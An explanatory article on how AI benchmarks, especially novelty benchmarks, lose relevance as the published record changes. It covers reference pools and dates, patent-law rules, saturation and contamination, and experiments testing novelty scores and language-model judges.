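# How AI benchmarks lose novelty and relevance as published knowledge changes, and how evaluators can track it

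## What counts as new, and when a benchmark is out of date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to compare AI systems, including systems from different years. Most benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved. Some newer ones test whether a system can produce something nobody has published, such as a research idea or a mathematical proof. In both cases, the score depends on what is known on a particular day. Even if the benchmark stays the same, the correct answer to a factual question can change, and an idea that was new in March may be published by June.

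*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It treated each benchmark as a task and a metric that are used together to measure a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's answer equals the stored one. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% use exact match for at least part of their scoring. Exact match requires a correct answer stored in advance, which is impossible for a task like "propose something new". A novelty benchmark therefore needs a body of earlier work and a judge to compare the output with it.

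### Novelty relative to a pool and a date

*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) briefly surveys the ways researchers have defined novelty. A work may be new because it contains an element of knowledge found in no earlier work, or because it is far from the existing literature, a definition that makes novelty a matter of degree. It may also be new because it combines familiar elements in a way nobody has tried, or puts a familiar element in a new setting. All of these definitions compare the work with what came before it. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) conclude that a paper has no intrinsic novelty, only novelty relative to some body of prior work. They write a novelty score as $s(P, C)$, where $P$ is the paper and $C$ is the collection it is compared with, and state axioms for how the score should change when $C$ changes.

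That collection is the *reference pool*. (For a factual benchmark, the reference pool is the set of accepted answers.) To follow a verdict through time, the notation also needs the judge and the calendar:

$$v = J(x, C_{r,a})$$

Here $x$ is the output and $J$ is the *novelty judge*, which may be a person, a language model or a formula. The pool $C_{r,a}$ contains the works with a publication date no later than $r$ that the assessor has found by day $a$. The verdict $v$ is "new" or "not new".

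Changing any of these can change the verdict. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguise a published paper as a new research proposal. The correct verdict is "not new" if the original is in the pool and "new" if it has been removed. The verdict can also depend on the judge. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), language models rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, but experts in the field sharply disagreed.

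The *reference date* $r$ is the latest publication date allowed in the pool. The *assessment date* $a$ is the day somebody makes the judgment. A language model also has a *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data. Two cutoffs can matter, because one model may have produced the output and another may be judging it.

Liu and colleagues had to keep these dates apart when they tested the novelty checks that automated research systems use to filter their own ideas. They set March 2026 as the line between earlier and later papers. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a training cutoff of January 2026, and the model that labelled some of the data had a cutoff of August 2025. Both cutoffs were deliberately earlier than March 2026, because a judge trained on the later papers might recognise them even if the search pool left them out. Liu and Zhai concede that this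 problem cannot be fully solved, because an experimenter can redirect a language model's searches to a chosen pool but cannot change what the model learned in training.

An invented example shows how the verdicts can differ. A language model with a training cutoff in December proposes, the following March, lining irrigation pipes with a wax that imitates the surface of a lotus leaf, so that silt does not stick. An assessor searches the literature that month, finds nothing like it and records the idea as new. In May an engineering group independently publishes the same proposal. The next year somebody finds a 1998 thesis that describes the lining and had been on the open shelves of a university library all along.

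| Judged in | Reference date | Closest work the assessor has found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | none | new |
| June | March | none | new |
| June | June | the May paper | not new |
| The next year | March of the first year | the 1998 thesis | not new |

The two June judgments were made about the same idea on the same day, and both are reasonable given what was known then. One is about whether the idea was new when the model produced it, and the other is about whether it is new to a reader in June. A language model acting as judge can confuse the two. If its training data ran to the end of May, it may reject the idea even when the pool stops in March.

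### Later work, and earlier work found late

The May paper is *later work*. The assessor adds it to the pool only when moving the reference date forward. It makes the idea less new to a present-day reader but does not remove the idea's priority. The claim that the idea was new in March depends only on the record up to March, so nothing that appears in May can make it false.

The 1998 thesis is an example of *earlier work found late*. The reference date is the same, but the assessor now knows more. The thesis was already available in March, so the assessor's March verdict was false from the start, however careful the search. Similarly, some AI solutions to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open were judged new until someone found earlier work.

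An evaluator should therefore keep the label "new in March" when later work appears, and remove it when earlier work turns up. Neither is possible if the benchmark stores only the label "novel", with no date. In *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025) say that novelty labels from human experts go out of date quickly as new ideas become established knowledge. They used this ageing to build a test set without experts, labelling 80 papers from the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as novel, and the 99 most cited NeurIPS papers of 2015 to 2020 as not novel. They assume the older papers were novel when they appeared. "Not novel" is a fair label for those papers in 2025, but it would be false for most of them if the reference date were their year of publication.

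Liu and colleagues built a test set of 400 machine-generated proposals. Each has at least one contribution that a labelling model found in papers from after March 2026, and none that it found in earlier papers. A good novelty check should judge them all new, although a reader today could find parts of them in print. The labelling model may have missed forerunners of some proposals, because it compared each one with only the eight nearest papers from its pool of earlier work, and those pools had a median size of 174.

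Researchers can also mix the dates by accident. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) presents a score based on distances between medical subject headings, the curated terms librarians use to index biomedical literature. The study acknowledges that the calculation may include links between terms from after a paper's publication, which would lower the paper's estimated novelty. A separate network of terms for each year would fix this, and the study proposes it as future work.

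*Plato-Bio* (2026) describes a stricter design for a system that screens biological hypotheses. A test fails if any record in the pool is dated on or after the cutoff, or has no date. The paper notes that the resulting labels "describe corpus state and do not assert biological truth". This caveat is right, because a fixed cutoff excludes later work but does not guard against earlier papers being missing from the collection.

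### The rule in patent law

Patent law has a settled rule for judging novelty as of a set date. The European Patent Office (EPO) applies Article 54 of its founding treaty. The current edition, the EPO's *European Patent Convention* (2026), counts an invention as new when it lies outside the "state of the art", meaning everything made public before the filing date, whether in writing, in speech or by use. The filing date is therefore the reference date, and an article published later does not count against the applicant, even if it appears long before the examiner reaches the case. If the applicant filed for the same invention elsewhere in the previous twelve months and claims priority from that filing, Article 89 moves the reference date back to the date of that earlier filing.

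Examiners also have to avoid hindsight. According to the EPO's *Chapter VI*, part of the office's guidelines on novelty, they must read an earlier publication as a skilled person would have read it on the day it appeared. The same rule would be useful for a language model reading a 1998 thesis, because its training data includes decades of later science.

According to an earlier edition of the EPO's guidelines, *Part G*, a source can be from any place, in any language and of any age, but the examiner will mainly have the documents in the search report. Examiners can therefore miss earlier work, and the convention allows challenges after grant. Any person may oppose a patent within nine months of the notice of its grant, and lack of novelty is one of the permitted grounds. If the opposition succeeds in full, the office revokes the patent, and Article 68 treats it as having had no effect "from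 the outset". Revocation corresponds to striking out a verdict after earlier work turns up.

Article 54 also counts European applications that were filed earlier but not yet published on the new application's filing date, even though no outsider could have found them. Article 55 disregards some disclosures from the six months before filing, such as those that abused the applicant's confidence. Anyone building a novelty benchmark will face similar edge cases and will need to decide how to treat preprints, talks and privately circulated manuscripts. The convention also separates novelty from *inventive step*, the requirement in Article 56 that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person. Novelty scores often combine the two. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, for example, counts non-obviousness among the dimensions of novelty. Such a score can fall because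 an idea has come to look obvious, even when no earlier work containing it has been found.

### How a benchmark loses relevance

A benchmark is *relevant* as long as its scores are evidence about what its makers set out to measure. Bean and colleagues use a term from psychology, *construct validity*, for how well a score supports such claims. Some benchmarks never had much construct validity, and only 53.4% of the papers in their review offered any evidence about it. A benchmark that was sound at release can also lose relevance later in several ways.

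A benchmark can contain *stale answers*, which were right at release but are wrong now, such as the name of a prime minister who has since left office. A model that gives the current name is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) documents this fault in older question sets. Answers that were wrong from the start are a separate problem. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites an audit of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined.

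A benchmark of open problems stops measuring discovery once somebody publishes the solutions, because a system can then look them up or recall them. San Joaquin and colleagues also count a task as obsolete when it no longer matters. Their example is making words from a bag of letters, which one large benchmark weights equally with causal reasoning.

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. The answers may all still be true, but the score no longer shows whether the model worked them out or remembered them. Contamination is possible only if the material existed before the model's training cutoff, so a question set first written and posted in 2024 cannot have contaminated a model whose data end in 2023.

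A benchmark is *saturated* when nearly all the leading models score close to the top. This can happen without any change in outside knowledge. The answers to GSM8K's math problems haven't changed since its release, but models have become better at solving them. San Joaquin and colleagues list GSM8K among the benchmarks at or near their ceiling.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give saturation a stricter definition with two conditions: the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from noise, and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable at some lower level, Akhtar and colleagues speak of *stagnation*, which better models may end. They measure the bunching with an index,

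$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Since it takes the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, a high value can also mean stagnation.

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more on their saturation index, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends on how they calculate the standard error. To stop the largest test sets from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model gets 95% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best gets 93%, their method puts the index at about 0.89, but using all 1,000 questions in the formula would put it at about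 0.03. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

Saturation is more common among older benchmarks, rising from 42.9% of those released in the past two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation once the analysis accounted for other properties. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping the questions secret helps prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is thin, but it fits their view that developers can tune models to a familiar style of test without seeing the questions. They do not consider saturation a fault in itself,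 because scores bunched near the top of a valid benchmark may just mean that models can now do the task.

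## Experiments that change the literature and keep the paper fixed

If a paper's novelty is relative to a pool of earlier work, an experimenter can test a novelty judge by adding or removing earlier work while keeping the paper the same. The score should move in a predictable direction, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how novel the paper really is. Liu and Zhai built their benchmark this way, and it is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on how novelty scores respond as the published record grows.

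### The three rules and their tests

Under Liu and Zhai's axioms, a novelty score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content, rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper, and fall as the pool moves later in time. They treat these as minimum requirements, so a system could meet all of them and still judge novelty badly.

They chose ten research tasks, such as code generation, drug discovery and the analysis of brain recordings, from an archive that tags machine-learning papers by task, and sampled 100 papers for each. Each paper's pool contains the earlier papers with the same tag, plus the earlier works that paper cites.

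To test coverage, experimenters add an exact copy of the paper, or a language model's paraphrase of it, to the paper's own pool. In a finer version, a model splits the paper's abstract into about seven claims and rewords them. The experimenters then append a quarter of the claims, and eventually all of them, to the abstracts of similar papers in the pool. To test relevance, they replace the pool with one from a distant field or remove the works the paper cites.

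For the tests of time, they sort the pool by date and cut it into four windows with equal numbers of papers, from $W_1$, the oldest, to $W_4$, the newest. The *accumulation* test requires

$$s(P, W_{k+1}) < s(P, W_k) \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3,$$

because the later windows should contain more of what the paper $P$ has in common with its field. The *subsumption* test uses a further set $F$, made up of the first papers to appear after $P$, as many as there are in one window. Later authors may have taken up $P$'s contribution, so $P$ should look less new beside their work:

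$$s(P, F) < s(P, W_4).$$

A variant compares $F$ with the whole pool $C$ and requires $s(P, F) < s(P, C)$.

The subsumption test deliberately moves the reference date past the paper's publication. A low score against $F$ would mean only that the measure registers later work, not that the paper was unoriginal when it appeared. Most evaluators want to exclude later work. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write peer reviews, checks a review's claims about novelty only against papers published by the end of the submission year. That limit is a little loose, since a paper published in December can still count against one submitted in January of the same year.

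Liu and Zhai tested ten systems. The two that matter most for the results are formulas simple enough to work through by hand.

### Distance to the nearest earlier paper

The simpler formula comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Yin and colleagues trained one on the titles and abstracts of 23 million scientific publications, with 300 numbers per word. To score a paper, they average the vectors of all the words in its title and abstract, which gives a single vector $v_i$. They then calculate the cosine distance between that vector and the vector of every earlier paper $j$:

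$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{|v_i|\,|v_j|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The novelty score is a low percentile of these distances. At percentile zero, it is the distance to the nearest earlier paper. The benchmark uses this version, but Liu and Zhai replaced the original word vectors with a newer embedding model.

In an example with vectors of two numbers instead of 300, the paper is at (1, 0) and its pool contains papers at (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). All these vectors have length 1, so the distance to each pool paper is 1 minus that paper's first coordinate. The distances are 0.4 and 1.0, and the score is the smaller one, 0.4. If somebody then finds an earlier paper at (0.8, 0.6), which is at a distance of 0.2, the score drops to 0.2. Finding another at (0.28, 0.96), at a distance of 0.72, leaves the score at 0.2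 because that paper is not the nearest.

Adding a paper $Y$ can never raise this score:

$$s(P, C \cup \{Y\}) = \min\{\,s(P, C),\ d(P, Y)\,\} \le s(P, C)$$

The guarantee that additions to the literature can't make the paper look newer holds only while the vectors stay fixed and the percentile is zero. At the tenth percentile, adding a hundred irrelevant papers would push the cut-off further along the sorted list, which could make the paper look newer.

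Swapping one window for another doesn't guarantee a lower score either, because the old papers leave the pool as the new ones come in. Suppose the older window holds the two original papers, the nearer of them at 0.4, and the newer window holds papers at 0.5 and 0.7. The score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the literature is more recent. This happens whenever the nearest paper in the newer window is farther away than the nearest paper in the older one.

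Comparing the focal paper with separate windows of equal size is a more informative test than comparing it with a growing pool. Nearest-paper distance can fail the growing-pool test only by a tie, because adding papers never increases the distance to the nearest one. An earlier version of the benchmark compared the 300 oldest papers with the full pool that contained them, and the measure passed for 94% of papers. It also compared 300 papers published after the focal paper with the usually much larger pool of earlier ones, and the measure passed for only 11%. The difference in size probably explains much of both figures, since a small set is less likely to contain a paper close to the focal one.

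Yin and colleagues tested whether the distance measures novelty by asking scientists to rate one of their own recent papers, and received 825 responses. The distance correlated with ratings of novelty in discovering or identifying things such as substances or phenomena. It had mostly no significant correlation with novelty in explaining something, and a slightly negative one with novelty in creating methods or materials. This makes sense for a measure built from words, because new explanations often don't introduce new terms the way new molecules do.

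The embedding also goes out of date. Yin and colleagues trained a second embedding on text up to 2010 and used it to measure distances between papers from 2010 to 2018. For more recent papers, its distances agreed less with an independent measure based on shared references, probably because the training text lacked newer words. A formula that relies on an embedding therefore has its own training cutoff. An evaluator who keeps the old embedding will measure new vocabulary badly, but replacing it changes the measure itself.

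### Relative neighbour density

Wang and colleagues object that raw distances are not comparable between fields, because papers lie closer together in some than in others. Their measure, relative neighbour density, compares a paper with its own surroundings. It starts by finding the 100 papers nearest to the idea. For the idea and for each of those neighbours, it then calculates the average cosine distance to the 50 papers nearest to that item:

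$$ND(v) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} d(v, v_k)$$

Despite the name, a high value means a sparse neighbourhood. The novelty score is the percentage of the 100 neighbours whose value is no higher than the idea's own:

$$\text{score}_i = 100 \times \frac{|\{\,j : ND_j \le ND_i\,\}|}{100}$$

If the idea's average distance is 0.30 and 85 of its neighbours have averages of 0.30 or less, it scores 85.

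Relative density solves the problem of comparing fields. Wang and colleagues report that it reached an AUROC of 0.795 on a mixed set of computer science and medical papers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel paper outscores a randomly chosen non-novel one, so 0.5 is guessing. A measure based on raw distance to the five nearest abstracts scored only 0.362 on that set, although it did slightly better than relative density on computer science alone (0.856 against 0.820).

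A drawback is that the score can now rise when the literature grows. Suppose several new papers appear close to one of the idea's outer neighbours but not close to the idea. That neighbour's average might fall from 0.31 to 0.29, below the idea's 0.30. The idea's score would then rise to 86, making it look newer because more papers had been published on an adjacent topic.

### Copies, paraphrases and scattered claims

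Eight of the ten systems give a score for each paper. Two of these are the formulas above. SemNovel measures distances on a two-dimensional map of the literature, and FastTextLOF scores a paper by how crowded the area around its title is. ARC, a check from an automated research system, counts overlapping keywords. The other three use language models. Among them, NovaScore compares a paper with the pool claim by claim, and the AI Scientist judge, from another automated research system, searches the pool and gives a verdict.

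The last of the eight is RAG-Novelty, which Lin, Peng and Fang designed to imitate a reviewer who looks up similar papers before judging (*Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, 2024). It retrieves the most similar abstracts and asks a language model for a score, telling it that a later average date among the retrieved papers generally indicates a more novel paper. In the version Liu and Zhai tested, the model is given the paper's title and abstract, but only the average similarity and average date of the retrieved papers.

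The table shows the percentage of papers for which each score moved in the right direction. A tie counts as a failure.

| System | Exact copy added | Pool from a distant field | All four windows in order | Later work below newest earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-paper distance | 100 | 100 | 24 | 42 |
| Relative neighbour density | 99 | 99 | 16 | 36 |
| SemNovel | 43 | 5 | 10 | 54 |
| FastTextLOF | 52 | 65 | 4 | 50 |
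| NovaScore | 73 | 46 | 1 | 31 |
| AI Scientist judge (three tasks only) | 70 | 89 | 9 | 40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 29 | 0 | 17 |
| ARC | 100 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

When an exact copy of a paper is added to the literature pool, the paper's RAG-Novelty score falls in only 28% of cases. It does not change in 53% and rises in 19%. Liu and Zhai got similar results on one task with a different language model, so they attribute the problem to RAG-Novelty's design. The copy shifts two averages slightly, but its text is never given to the model.

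SemNovel fails for another reason. It redraws its map each time the pool changes, so every distance can change at once, and adding a copy of the paper raises the score more often than it lowers it. When Liu and Zhai held the map fixed, SemNovel's pass rate with a pool from a distant field rose from at most 40% on any task to at least 99%. Repeating an evaluation with a larger pool could cause the same fault if the software refits its map or vectors to the new data.

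A harder test plants an increasing share of a paper's claims in the pool, from none to all. FastTextLOF could not be tested this way because it uses only titles. None of the other seven systems lowered its score at every step for more than 8% of papers, and several rarely changed their scores at all. Nearest-paper distance averaged 0.230 with no claims planted, 0.211 with a quarter and 0.206 with all of them. Most of the drop comes at the start because the formula uses only the distance to the nearest paper, and planting further claims in other papers usually leaves that distance unchanged.

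The two remaining systems do not give scores, so they had to be tested differently. One is a tournament in which a language model compares papers in pairs and predicts which one a conference accepted. A paper's rank fell about as often after the experimenters inserted an unrelated paper as after they inserted a copy. The other, OpenNovelty, reads the candidate papers and checks each claimed contribution against them. It identified every planted copy and more than three quarters of the sets of scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. This is the benchmark's best result on coverage, but it does not extend to the tests of time. It also comes from only 100 papers, because OpenNovelty uses about half a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on each.

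### Pools from different years

Nearest-paper distance does best on the accumulation test, but it puts all four windows in the right order for only 24% of papers. This is better than the 12.5% that Liu and Zhai give as the chance level, which treats each of the three comparisons as a coin toss. A random ordering of four scores would be right only one time in 24, or about 4%.

It separates the two oldest windows for 73% of papers, the middle pair for 66% and the two newest for 60%. Some of this decline is expected because in a fast-growing field the newest windows span only a few months. Averaged over many papers, the scores fall with time, and a statistical test for trend found this fall on all ten tasks for nearest-paper distance and on nine for relative density. An evaluator could cautiously use these measures to track the average novelty of a large collection, but not the novelty of a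 single paper.

The results on subsumption are worse. No system reliably scores a paper lower against later work than against the newest earlier work, and both formulas score it higher more often than lower. In the variant that compares later work with the whole pool, the pass rates depend on the size of the pool, which is about four times as large as the set of later papers. When Liu and Zhai replaced the pool with a random sample the same size as the later set, the pass rate for relative density fell from 57% to 28%, and the rate for nearest-paper distance rose from 25% to 50%.

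Liu and Zhai conclude that the systems detect the era of a pool, though weakly, more than its content. Their main evidence is the average score from nearest-paper distance, which is 0.252 against the newest earlier window and 0.259 against later work. If the measure tracked the spread of a paper's ideas, the score against later work should be lower. The higher score is what one would expect if a paper most resembles the writing of its own time and grows more distant from both earlier and later work.

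The later papers may have appeared too soon to take up the paper's ideas, since the set reaches a median of only 232 days past publication. Liu and Zhai therefore repeated the test on the 22% of papers whose later set includes at least one work that cites them, and all the systems run on the full set of tasks stayed close to chance or below it. This check helps, but a citation is weak evidence that a later abstract repeats the earlier contribution, and most of these systems read only titles and abstracts. The experiment also cannot separate a change in vocabulary from a change in topics. If a field has moved on to other problems, its later papers are farther from the earlier paper in content. In either case, old ideas may look newer than they did before if someone rejudges them against recent papers only.

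The benchmark also covers only AI papers, and its pools hold one or two thousand of them, while Wang and colleagues searched databases with about 28 million. Liu and Zhai argue that the small pools make their tests easy, and that a system that fails here will do much worse in practice. That is plausible for nearest-paper distance, but SemNovel was designed for tens of millions of documents and seems to suffer from the small pools. For systems built on language models, the experiment measures only how much the pool adds to what the model learned in training.

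### Earlier work that reviewers named

A planted copy is artificial, so Liu and Zhai also collected real cases in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. They searched the public reviews of 8,294 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2022 and 2023. Phrases like "already been done" turned up 4,109 sentences, and a language model then picked out the genuine disputes and identified the works the reviewers meant. This produced 563 pairs of a submission and an earlier work. In 353 of them, the submission had not cited the earlier work. The test used the 197 pairs whose earlier work was in the benchmark's own collection. A second language model checked 50 of the pairs and judged that 86% had both a genuine dispute and the right earlier work.

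For each pair, the experimenters scored the disputed paper twice, once with the named work in the pool and once without it. This mimics what happens when an assessor finds earlier work late and corrects the record.

| System | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-paper distance | 50 | 147 | 0 |
| Relative neighbour density | 67 | 126 | 4 |
| NovaScore | 47 | 103 | 47 |

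The zero in the top row is guaranteed, since adding a paper cannot raise a minimum. That guarantee is of little practical use, because the score usually did not fall either. In the 147 ties, which make up three quarters of the cases, adding work that a human expert considered damaging to the paper's novelty had no effect on the score because another paper in the pool was already nearer. NovaScore's changes split evenly between right and wrong, so they look like noise.

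The formulas do place the named work near the disputed paper, at a median rank of eighth among its neighbours. Liu and Zhai estimate that a score based on about twenty neighbours would respond in more than half of the cases. An average over a fixed number of nearest papers would also keep the useful property of the minimum, because adding a paper can only replace one of those papers with a closer one. These pairs are probably easier than most real searches, because they favour well-known earlier work that was already in the collection.

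### Labels taken from dates

To check whether a novelty score is right, and not only whether it moves the right way, researchers need papers whose novelty is known. One shortcut is to infer novelty from the publication date, as Lin and colleagues did for SchNovel, a set of 15,000 pairs of papers from six fields. The papers in each pair were published two to ten years apart, and the benchmark always counts the later one as more novel.

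Newer papers can build on more, so the assumption that the newer paper in a pair is more novel may hold on average, but it fails when a routine recent paper is paired with an older one that opened up a field. It also rewards a system for guessing dates. RAG-Novelty, whose prompt includes the average date of similar papers and tells the model to favour later ones, got the best results on SchNovel, with accuracies from 58% in mathematics to 73% in quantitative finance. In computer science, another prompting method chose correctly 55% of the time when the papers were two years apart and 79% when they were ten years apart. That increase is equally consistent with a growing difference in novelty and a growing difference in era.

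The prompts for these comparisons also set the research landscape of 2024 as the standard for each paper's novelty, even when one of the papers was published in 2009. Later work therefore counts against the older paper, so the answer is weak evidence of which paper was more original when it appeared.

Wang and colleagues use dates for a different reason, which is that experts' novelty labels go out of date. This is true of labels that carry no date. They built one dataset from NeurIPS, using recent papers and older, highly cited ones, and another from *Nature Medicine*. In the *Nature Medicine* set, the novel examples are 66 articles from August 2024 to February 2025, and the non-novel examples are the journal's 99 most cited articles of the past 15 years.

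Their example of a non-novel paper is *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. On their map of the literature, it sits in a dense cluster of similar papers. Many of those papers presumably exist because of it, so a pool that ended in early 2017 would not contain them.

Wang and colleagues concede that old, famous papers may be too easy to tell from new ones, and that borderline cases such as recent rejections would be a harder test. A more serious problem is that every novel paper in both of their sets is more recent than every non-novel one, so a program that read only the year of publication would get a perfect score. The same is true of SchNovel. There is evidence that novelty measures respond to the era of a text, so good results on such tests only weakly support any of these measures.

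### Labels taken from reviewers

Reviewers' ratings avoid the problem with dates. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked its reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately from a paper's overall merit. Liu and Zhai selected papers on which the reviewers agreed, 100 with high and 100 with low ratings on each scale. The conference accepted 88 of the papers rated high for technical novelty and rejected 99 of those rated low. For empirical novelty, it accepted 95 of the high-rated papers and rejected 99 of the low-rated ones.

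This overlap alone does not prove that the ratings are faulty, since reviewers may accept papers because they are novel, and the choice of extreme cases exaggerates the pattern. RAG-Novelty provides stronger evidence. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of technical novelty, while no other system exceeded 0.18. When Liu and Zhai gave it the retrieval summary of the wrong paper each time, the correlation was still 0.68, so the system that agrees best with the reviewers ignores the earlier literature. It also predicts which papers the conference accepted, with an AUROC of 0.83, so it is probably responding to how good an abstract sounds.

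Memorization could also have explained the result, because these reviews are likely to be in the models' training data. But when Liu and Zhai asked the language model behind RAG-Novelty to predict acceptance directly, it did almost as well with a thorough paraphrase of the abstract as with the original, and it could name the conference for only about 1% of papers. If a model can match the ratings without looking at earlier work, agreement with those ratings cannot show whether a measure detects novelty.

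*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) tests a system that compares a paper with retrieved earlier work and rates its novelty from 1 to 5. The labels come from two years of ICLR reviews, with ten papers at each level. The best configuration was off by 1.16 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a simple similarity baseline. But because the set is balanced, answering 3 every time would give an average error of 1.20, only 0.04 points worse than the best configuration.

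Expert opinion is still the usual standard for judging novelty, short of waiting to see which ideas later papers support. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot*, reports on a competition in which more than 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams tried to predict their ratings. A language-model system that reads a paper's full text and references won. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* describes the ratings as one of the largest datasets of their kind. Because they do not come from decisions to accept or reject papers, they avoid one source of confusion between novelty and quality, although experts may still give higher novelty ratings to papers they consider good. The ratings will also age, so a team that tests a new measure on them in 2030 will have to restrict it to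 the literature the experts could have known.

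## Experiments that keep the literature fixed and change the judge

Limiting the literature to a cutoff date keeps the reference pool constant, but the verdict can still change with a different judge or a differently worded question. Suppose a team finds that 90% of a set of ideas looked new in 2024 and only 70% look new in 2026. Before attributing the drop to two years of new publications, the team needs to know how much the figure could have changed without them. Recent experiments suggest that a different judge or prompt could account for a gap of that size.

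### One question in several wordings

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tests language models as novelty judges, changing one feature of the test at a time. The labels come from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A language model picked out the passages in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator agreed with 47 of the 50 passages checked. A paper counts as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counts as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with ratings in the bottom tenth. This gave 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones.

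The filter on ratings removes doubtful cases, but it also makes the labels depend on general quality. The novelty ratings that Liu and Zhai took from earlier years of ICLR had the same problem.

A second set keeps the 154 novel papers and pairs them with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of a research area. The judges see every idea as an abstract. Sternlicht and colleagues had a model cut the experimental results from the human abstracts, because Claude's ideas had not been carried out and had no results to report.

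Six models served as judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. In the single format, the judge read one idea and decided whether it was novel enough for a leading conference. In the paired format, it chose the more novel of two ideas from the same research area. Language models can favour an idea because of its position, so each judge saw each pair six times, three in each order. The idea it chose more often won, and an even split was a tie.

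The largest effect came from switching between two short prompts in the paired format. The first prompt states that reviewers for a top AI conference found one idea novel and the other not, and the judge must pick the one they found novel. The second doesn't mention reviewers, and the judge must simply pick the novel idea. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict differed between the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs.

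These percentages correspond to 81 and 86 of the 154 pairs. The instability would be real even if some of the labels were wrong. If GPT-5.4 gets 81 more pairs right with one prompt than with the other, its answers must differ on at least 81 pairs, and at most one of the two answers for each of those pairs can be right. Few of the changes were to a tie, so GPT-5.4 mostly reversed its choice.

The next table gives the percentage of these pairs that each judge got right under each of four prompts, with a tie counted as half right. The reference prompt is long and includes a definition of novelty and a warning not to reward trivial combinations of known methods.

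| Judge | Reference prompt | "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | "Which is novel?" | "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |

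Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score is suspicious because only a real submission has reviewers, so a judge could answer the first short question by spotting which abstract a machine wrote. The last column counts against this explanation, because that prompt also mentions reviewers and every judge did worse with it. Sternlicht and colleagues also rewrote all the ideas as short plans with the same two fields, purpose and mechanism, to remove differences in style. The prompts still shifted the scores in the same directions, and some prompt changes flipped more than two thirds of the verdicts. But a plan may still carry traces of its origin, so neither check settles whether judges were spotting machine-written text.

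The same edit can affect two judges very differently. On pairs of human papers, and with ties counted as failures, dropping the reviewers from the question cost Claude Opus 4.6 21 points and GPT-5.4 only about 7. GPT-5.4 therefore looked like the steadier judge until the generated ideas came in. In the single format, removing the warnings about trivial combinations raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the set with generated ideas by 12.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.2. (The score here is macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "novel" verdicts that are correct with the share of novel ideas it finds, and macro-F1 averages that figure with the same figure for "not novel".)

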